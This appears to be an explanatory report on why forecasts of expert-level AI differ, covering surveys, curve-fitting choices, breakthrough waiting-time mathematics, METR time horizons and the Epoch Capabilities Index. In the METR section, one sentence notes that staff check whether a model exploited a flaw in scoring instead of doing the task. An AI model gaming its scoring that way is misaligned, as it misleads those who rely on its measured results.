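# Why forecasts of when AI will match expert professionals are unreliable: leaps after breakthroughs and extrapolated trends

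## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. It has no settled method. Some forecasters survey researchers, some fit curves to test results, some model how much AI will speed up its own development, and others reason from the history of earlier technologies. Much of this work concerns expert-level AI, which is AI that can do the work of a profession such as law, medicine or accountancy as well as experienced practitioners do. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades.

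The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May poll of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions). Panelists forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

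Other forecasters think that AI may well beat top experts at nearly everything within about two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has forecast 18 months for professional work. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives somewhat less than even odds that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Definitions cannot explain why these dates are earlier than the panel's, because top experts are a higher bar than the 90th percentile, which should make the dates later, if anything. The two forecasts were made half a year apart, and the news in between may account for part of the difference.

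To qualify for the panel's forecast, an AI system must be on sale, must beat the 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the overall chance passes 50% some way after 2050. This calculation is only approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

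A single date can also misrepresent a forecaster's view. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, in which the most likely year was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. A journalist could have reported any of these years as his forecast. *Broad Timelines* concludes that because well-informed people continue to disagree, everyone else should consider a wide range of dates. That is good advice for someone who cannot judge between the forecasters, but some forecasters may still have better evidence than others.

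Even the form of the question changes the answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answers put it 17 years away. They asked others how likely this was by given years, and those answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast from both groups was 2047.

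When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they differ by almost 70 years, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made automating every occupation seem harder.

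### Four events that forecasters run together

Zvi lists six things people mean by AI "timelines", from the development of a system with particular abilities to human extinction. Four events matter for professional work, and one can happen long before the next.

The easiest milestone to check is passing a professional exam. Exams resemble benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects include professional law and medicine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, against roughly 90% for human experts. MMLU is therefore close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between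 them. But unlike an exam question, a client's problem often comes without all the necessary facts or an agreed answer.

Doing single tasks as well as an expert is a harder test. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 predominantly digital occupations, with work products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *GDPval* from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees a model's work and a human expert's work side by side, without labels, and ranks them.

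How well AI performs depends heavily on what counts as success. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. The graders judged 60% of the responses usable without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and only 27% better than an average worker's. Legal tasks had the lowest share of responses usable without edits of any job family, at 49.8%. Older and smaller models pull these averages down. On the other hand, the researchers kept only tasks on which an AI model had estimated that AI would save workers at least 10% of their time, which excluded the work least suited to AI.

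Doing a whole job unsupervised takes more than being able to do each of its tasks. Someone has to work out what needs doing, notice that a document is missing, and catch mistakes before they reach the client. Errors may also compound. Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, AI succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell much more slowly with task length in practice. At a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. However, their tasks were self-contained and came with written instructions, and much of the difficulty of a job is in working out what the instructions should be.

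An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research work. Naam attributes this to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

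The remaining event is the use of AI in place of professionals, which depends on employers, clients, regulators and insurers as well as on AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They argue that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Forecasters who consider both AI's capabilities and its economic effects do answer the two questions differently. Tetlock (2026) and co-authors asked five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts.

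Measured against these four events, the forecasts have different targets. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about single tasks, though nearly all of them in every desk occupation, and leaves open whether AI could do the last tenth of a job. Lifland and colleagues consider whole jobs, as do Grace and colleagues in their question about occupations, where they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". None of the three predicts when professionals will lose their work to AI.

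### Three meanings of "linear extrapolation"

A trend is the direction and pace of change in a series of past measurements. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to those measurements and extending the curve into the future. People often call this "linear" whatever curve they use, but the choice of curve can affect the forecast more than the data does.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the best AI scored 10% in 2024, 14% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and *t* is the number of years after 2026.

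In its simplest sense, linear extrapolation extends a straight line through the scores themselves. The score rose by 10 points in two years, so the forecaster adds 5 points a year and predicts a score of 20 + 5*t*.

Other forecasters draw the straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the line shows exponential growth. The invented score doubled in two years, so its doubling time is two years and the formula is 20 × 2^(*t*/2).

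The same three scores also fit the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, is steepest in the middle and flattens towards a ceiling. In the most common form, the logistic curve, the ratio of success to failure grows by a constant factor each year. Here the ratio rises from 1:9 to about 1:6 to 1:4, a factor of 1.5 a year, and the formula is 100 / (1 + 4 × 1.5^(−*t*)). The logarithm of the ratio, the log-odds, rises in a straight line, so people also call this method linear.

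| Year | Straight line in scores | Straight line on a logarithmic scale | S-curve with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| 2028 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 2030 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 2032 | 50% | impossible (over 100%) | 74% |
| 2035 | 65% | impossible (over 100%) | 91% |
| Score reaches 90% in | 2040 | 2030 | late 2034 |

All three curves pass within a point of every past score, and a year later they differ by only about three points, which ordinary noise in test results could hide. But the dates when they reach 90% span a decade. An S-curve with a ceiling of 50% would fit the past scores about equally well and never reach 90%. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about distant dates from a short series of scores without some other reason to prefer one curve.

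Each usage occurs in real work. Patwardhan and colleagues use the plain sense when they report that performance on GDPval is improving "roughly linearly over time". Grace and colleagues also made a plain linear forecast. They asked researchers to estimate how much of the distance to human level their field had covered since they joined it, and assumed the same pace for the rest. The median result was 19 years. Time horizons are the usual case for a logarithmic scale. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Unlike the invented score, a horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so exponential growth in it does not lead to an impossible number. Mertens and colleagues use log-odds to relate success to the length of a task.

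### Breakthroughs and discontinuities

A breakthrough is a new idea or method that makes possible what more effort with the old methods would not have achieved in a similar time. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity well above its earlier trend, and researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Either can happen without the other. A series of modest breakthroughs can produce a smooth trend, and a jump can come from a sudden increase in spending or a change in the scoring rule.

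The size of a discontinuity also depends on the trend it is measured against. Suppose the invented score leaps from 20% to 45% in 2027. The straight line in scores would have reached 45% in 2031, so the leap is four years early. The exponential curve would have reached 45% early in 2028, so the leap is little more than a year early. Two people who extrapolate different curves can therefore disagree about whether the same result is unusual.

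Mertens and colleagues looked for a related kind of abruptness. They distinguish a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, from a "rising tide", in which success improves across short and long tasks together. They found mostly rising tides. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%. Six quarters is a short time to look for rare events, so the result is better evidence about how AI normally improves than about whether a leap could come.

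### Where the four views part

There are four main views about when AI will match expert professionals. The first is that current methods will fall short of expert-level work, so the date depends on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. The second is that measured progress has been regular enough to extrapolate. The third is that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress will be faster than past trends suggest. The fourth is that even if AI improves quickly, professional practice will change more slowly. Sarma and colleagues trace such differences to three questions: whether existing methods are sufficient, how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level at key tasks, and how quickly the economy will absorb what AI can do. A person can consistently hold more than one of these views. Someone who expects AI research by AI to lead to expert-level work in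 2028 may still expect most patients to see a human doctor in 2040, because the 2040 forecast is about the use of AI in place of professionals, while the first three views are mainly about what AI can do.

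## The view that breakthroughs set the date

If expert-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a forecaster who names a year for it is guessing. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made this case in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* by separating two kinds of forecast. Some assume that AI will come from "grind", meaning hard work and money. Others assume that it will take insight, meaning unexpected new ideas.

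People predict the pace of steady work fairly well. Making a video game takes a lot of creative work, but publishers' release dates are often too optimistic and seldom wildly wrong, because the industry has plenty of experience with such projects. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is an extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a predictable curve.

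Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have seldom tried to predict when someone will prove it, because they know the missing idea might come at any time. Forecasting AI is even harder, because nobody knows which insights AI lacks, or how many, while mathematicians at least know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to establish.

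A forecaster who relies on grind must therefore first show that AI needs no new insight. The claim that AI will match people once computers reach a certain speed depends on this, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left the argument for it out. Someone who extends a benchmark trend until it reaches the level of an experienced lawyer has to make the same argument.

Armstrong and Sotala also examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, compiled by two researchers and going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.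 Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

These numbers show that the experts had no reliable method in common. They are weaker evidence that insight was the problem, because Armstrong and Sotala did not sort the 95 predictions into grind and insight and compare the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala also suggest that lack of feedback could explain the poor results. Experts develop good judgment when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever seen it arrive. Today's forecasters at least get quick feedback on smaller predictions, such as next year's benchmark scores.

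### Rutherford and Szilard

The best-known story about an unforeseeable idea comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own later account, he thought of a way to do it soon afterwards as he crossed a street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could trigger the same reaction in another atom, and the process would sustain itself.

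This is only one piece of evidence about forecasting, and people retell it because it is striking. Learning how often leading experts are wrong in this way would also require counting the dismissals that proved right, which people rarely retell.

Szilard had his idea almost at once, but a working reactor took nine more years and a second discovery. He did not know which element would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium could be split, which surprised almost everyone and made a chain reaction practical. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Someone who heard Szilard's idea in 1933 and predicted nuclear power within 18 months would have been wrong too. Rutherford's mistake was to be sure that something would not happen, so the story counts against confident late dates for AI at least as much as against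 early ones.

### What AI may still lack

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives a careful defence of this view in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do any mental work a person can. Ord asks whether AI research is mostly hill-climbing, in which researchers make a small change to an existing design, keep it if the results improve, and repeat. If it is, AI can take over much of the work and progress could be explosive. He accepts that this may happen but thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI still needs major breakthroughs.

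Ord's argument depends on the difference between programming, where people know what they want and type it in, and research into a better basic design, where they don't yet know what they want. In July, Ord saw little evidence that AI could work that out for them. Ord thinks the date of AGI might not move much even if AI made programming instantaneous. Scientists' biographies suggest that ideas often come on holiday or after a night's sleep, and better tools do not make such ideas come sooner.

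Others think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end. LLMs learn mainly by predicting text. Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the views of two prominent critics. Yann LeCun thinks that the first AGI may come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but not from LLMs. Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alternatives to LLMs have attracted large investments. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists the main ones as world models, which learn to predict changes in their surroundings; pure reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error; and neurosymbolic AI, which adds explicit rules to neural networks.

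**Learning on the job.** The missing ability that critics name most often is continual learning, which means learning from experience at work and retaining the lessons. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in June 2025 that LLMs were useful helpers but did not improve the way an employee does. A model would pick up his preferences by the middle of a session but lose them by the next. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He thought that if AI stopped improving at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

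Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel later that year, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the problem was easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that the later stages of LLM training can ever become real continual learning. "I happen to believe that it isn’t possible," he wrote, in a line that a reader quoted in the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay. Commenters on both sides assumed that AI could not yet learn continually. One suggested a commercial reason, which was that a company whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade, and developers release new models every few months.

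Continual learning matters especially for professional work, because much of what makes a professional an expert is experience. Ord compares a superintelligent AI fresh from a data centre to an extraordinarily bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. He guesses that such an AI might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Thousands of copies working in different law firms could shorten the delay by pooling what they learned about difficult clients, but they would still have no experience of a kind of crisis that comes once in 30 years and has not come yet.

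**Learning from few examples.** AI generally needs far more practice than people do. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, which studied recordings of human games and then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to compete with the best players. Ord said in July 2026 that this weakness of deep learning "hasn’t gotten much better". It also hinders continual learning. A colleague who needs to see a task five or ten times is easy to train, but an AI that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations.

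Patel's critics think both gaps are matters of degree. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but Greenblatt thinks it is improving at both. Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do. If so, the gap might be real without delaying expert-level AI. Patel answered a version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing to the supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this teaching would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills for themselves. The supply chain is fair evidence of what AI companies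 expected at the time, though a company may well pay for a stopgap that it needs for only a year.

The evidence has changed most on **original insight**. Ord argued in July that AI had proved difficult statements but had not shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis seemed to require that kind of originality. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

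On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge had the initial plan, to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, but says that Claude was far ahead by the end. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the weaker proof largely assembled ideas people had already toyed with. His first impression of the November proof was that it did something "completely different".

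It is therefore hard to argue that AI cannot contribute major insights, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether it can do so where no computer can check the answer, as in much legal and medical work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. In July, Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord, reported that models still had trouble with complex real-world tasks, citing experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop.

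The same proof also tests Armstrong and Sotala's claim that nobody can schedule an insight. One week before the announcement, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035, according to a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Their estimate was about nine years too late, even though the quasi-Riemann result was already public. Armstrong and Sotala were right that the date was unpredictable, but anyone who inferred from this that the proof was far off was badly wrong.

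The most important gaps in AI's abilities may be ones that nobody has noticed. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written when OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was new, describes an imaginary robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It seems about to win everything, until someone enters it for tennis and finds that it cannot react to an opponent. Researchers may similarly not see what AI lacks until current methods reach their limits. Ord makes a similar point about one mathematics competition, where models went from a few per cent to near-perfect scores between late 2024 and the end of 2025 but still had a great deal of mathematics left to master. Ord used to think that one more benchmark might be enough and now wonders whether there could be ten more.

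This argument is hard to refute, but that is also a weakness, because however many abilities AI gains, a critic can always suppose that another is missing. The essay's own example is mixed evidence for the argument. Long chains of reasoning did require a new training method, as the critics had expected, but that method arrived within about two years of GPT-4.

### The mathematics of waiting

A simple model shows what the view implies about dates. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year. Divide the next *t* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of a breakthrough in any one is about λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of none in the whole period is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one breakthrough within *t* years is therefore 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

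Alexander counts three landmarks since modern deep learning emerged in 2010: the transformer, the network design behind LLMs (2017); training on human feedback, which produced chatbots (2022); and step-by-step reasoning (2024). Three in 16 years is about one every five years, which suggests that λ is about 0.2 per year.

At that rate, the chance of a breakthrough within 18 months is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The median wait is 3.5 years, shorter than the average of five because a few very long waits pull the average up. The wait has a 10% chance of being under about six months and a 10% chance of being over 11.5 years. In this model, the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the chance of a breakthrough, so after four years without one, the chance of one in the next year is still 18%.

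If AI needs two breakthroughs, and work on the second can begin only after the first, the chance of having both within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*)(1 + λ*t*). The λ*t* term subtracts the chance that exactly one has arrived. The chance of having both within 18 months drops to about 4%.

| Breakthroughs needed, one after another | Chance within 18 months | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | 10–90% range |
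|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 63% | 86% | 3.5 years | 0.5 to 11.5 years |
| Two | 4% | 26% | 59% | 8.4 years | 2.7 to 19.4 years |
| Three | 0.4% | 8% | 32% | 13.4 years | 5.5 to 26.6 years |

The wait depends on how many breakthroughs are needed and whether they must come one after another. If researchers can look for two at the same time, each at a rate of one in five years, the chance of having both within 18 months is 26% of 26%, or about 7%, and the median wait falls to 6.1 years.

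All of the inputs are uncertain. Three events are too few to establish a rate. An 80% confidence interval runs from one breakthrough every 2.4 years to one every 14.5, which puts the chance of a breakthrough within 18 months between 10% and 47%. The list is also a matter of judgment, because Alexander chose the landmarks in hindsight and they differ greatly in importance. If AI needs a breakthrough as large as deep learning, only one event on the list since the 1960s qualifies.

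The number of breakthroughs needed is even less certain. A forecaster who thinks one, two and three equally likely should average the first column of the table, which gives 10%. If this forecaster also sees a 30% chance that existing methods will produce expert-level AI within 18 months without a breakthrough, the overall chance is 30% plus 10% of the remaining 70%, or 37%. Most of that comes from the judgment about existing methods, which the model doesn't cover, so two people can accept the mathematics above and still disagree about next year.

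### Replies to the breakthrough view

Alexander mainly argues that needing a new paradigm does not necessarily put AGI too far off to worry about, although people often infer that it does. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted for *T* years will probably last about *T* more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends this rule when a forecaster knows nothing else. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. For an advance as important as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less.

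The formula *t*/(*T* + *t*) reproduces these figures. With *T* at nine years, it gives a 14% chance of a new paradigm within 18 months. A constant rate with the same nine-year median gives 11%, so the choice of model matters little in the near future. It matters much more later, since the chance reaches 90% after about 30 years under the constant rate but after 81 years under Lindy's law. The breakthrough view is therefore much more useful for judging whether to be confident in a forecast than for predicting the year.

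Some people who hold the view accept this. In June 2025, Patel treated continual learning as a huge obstacle but still gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032, because the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier. If the yearly chance of solving it stays constant, a seven-year median implies a 14% chance in the first 18 months. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of science. His median date for it is 2038, but he does not rule out its arrival within nine months.

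Assuming a constant rate may be too cautious. Alexander expects breakthroughs to come faster than Lindy's law implies because people have joined AI research at an unprecedented pace and AI is starting to contribute. If the rate λ doubled, the chance of one breakthrough within 18 months would rise from 26% to 45%, and the chance of two in sequence from 4% to 12%. The Riemann proof makes it more plausible that AI can help with the ideas as well as the programming. A co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario told Patel that once AI could do the programming, advances that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive within the same year.

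However, twice as many researchers need not mean twice as many breakthroughs, since they may duplicate each other's work and the easier ideas are found first. Patel also expects a slowdown after 2030. The computing power used to train the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and chip production, electricity and money cannot support that growth for much longer. Patel concludes that AGI will probably either come this decade or become much less likely in any given year. If so, the rate λ rises for a few years and then falls, and a forecaster who assumes a constant rate will put too little weight on the next few years and too much on the 2030s.

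A new idea also takes time to become a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they now have the computers to exploit a new idea quickly. But Patel notes that about two years separated GPT-4 from o1, even though o1's method, training models on problems with checkable answers, looks simple in hindsight. Delays like these greatly affect predictions about the next two years or so. If a breakthrough takes a year to turn into expert-level work, it has to happen in the first six months of an 18-month forecast, and the chance of one arriving in time falls from 26% to 10%. If it takes two years, the chance is zero unless somebody has already had the idea.

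Alexander's most ambitious argument is that the need for a breakthrough may not change the forecast. While larger LLMs keep improving, AI companies have little reason to risk switching to something else. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the existing alternatives, and then progress at the old pace. In that case a forecaster could extend the existing trend without knowing what would sustain it. Companies probably would search much harder if their current methods failed, and they could build on the other approaches that already receive billions in funding. But he assumes that one of the available ideas would work. Szilard had the right idea and plenty of motivation in 1933, but he still had to wait five years for someone to discover fission.

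## The view that measured progress can be extrapolated

People who extrapolate trends can accept that AI needs new ideas. They argue that progress comes from many ideas, most of them small, and that together these produce a steady rate of improvement even though nobody can predict any one of them.

The mathematics of waiting times partly supports this view. For a single breakthrough expected once every five years on average, the 10–90% range was 0.5 to 11.5 years. If expert-level AI instead needs 100 small advances, which arrive at random at a rate of 20 a year, the average wait is still five years, but the range narrows to between 4.4 and 5.7 years because short and long waits between advances tend to cancel out. This assumes that researchers who are stuck on one advance can make progress on another. If one of the hundred is both essential and hard, the wait for it determines the date, as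 in the breakthrough view.

Steady growth in the computing power behind leading models is the other reason to expect a smooth trend. If AI's abilities depend largely on computing power, they should improve steadily too, at least until the slowdown that Patel expects after 2030.

Progress in 2025 gave some support to this view. AI companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, so a leap seemed possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August on tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before,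 without any very large jumps.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the work as quickly as they can. It then calculates the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.

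METR then gives an AI model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs to see whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

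For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at a nine-hour task about 24% of the time, and its horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute. The 99% figure is only a rough estimate, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how a model would perform on work in which one failure in a hundred matters.

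A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An employer who learned which tasks a model consistently completes could get reliable work from it even if its time horizon were modest.

To find the trend, METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times for both versions (METR, 2026).

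| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure from 2019 in the newer column relies on older estimates for the earliest models. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 makes annual growth almost five times as large. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although METR also included slightly different models.

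METR has better grounds for the shape of the curve. In data up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because early data cannot establish where growth would level off.

By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and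 the doubling time on METR's earlier chart was four months.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A time horizon depends on one set of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which solves a common problem with benchmarks. Weak models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. But if some models have been tested on both, their results show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. A researcher can then compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new model tested only on the hard one.

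Ho and colleagues assume that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability, *C*, and a benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

The slope α is larger when a benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Only the gap between capability and difficulty matters, so the scale needs a fixed point. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

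On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%. If the difficulty were 5, both would score close to 0%, so that benchmark alone would not show the gap between them.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The rise was roughly linear, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power. This is good evidence for the trend view, because Ho and colleagues did not build the straight line into their method. They also found that capability predicted METR's horizons fairly well through the formula

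time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

If capability grows linearly, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. A gain of 0.55 a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

The published ECI uses the same approach with larger numbers. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place among 198 models in June 2026 with a score of 161. That is 11 points more than GPT-5 in ten months, or 13 points a year.

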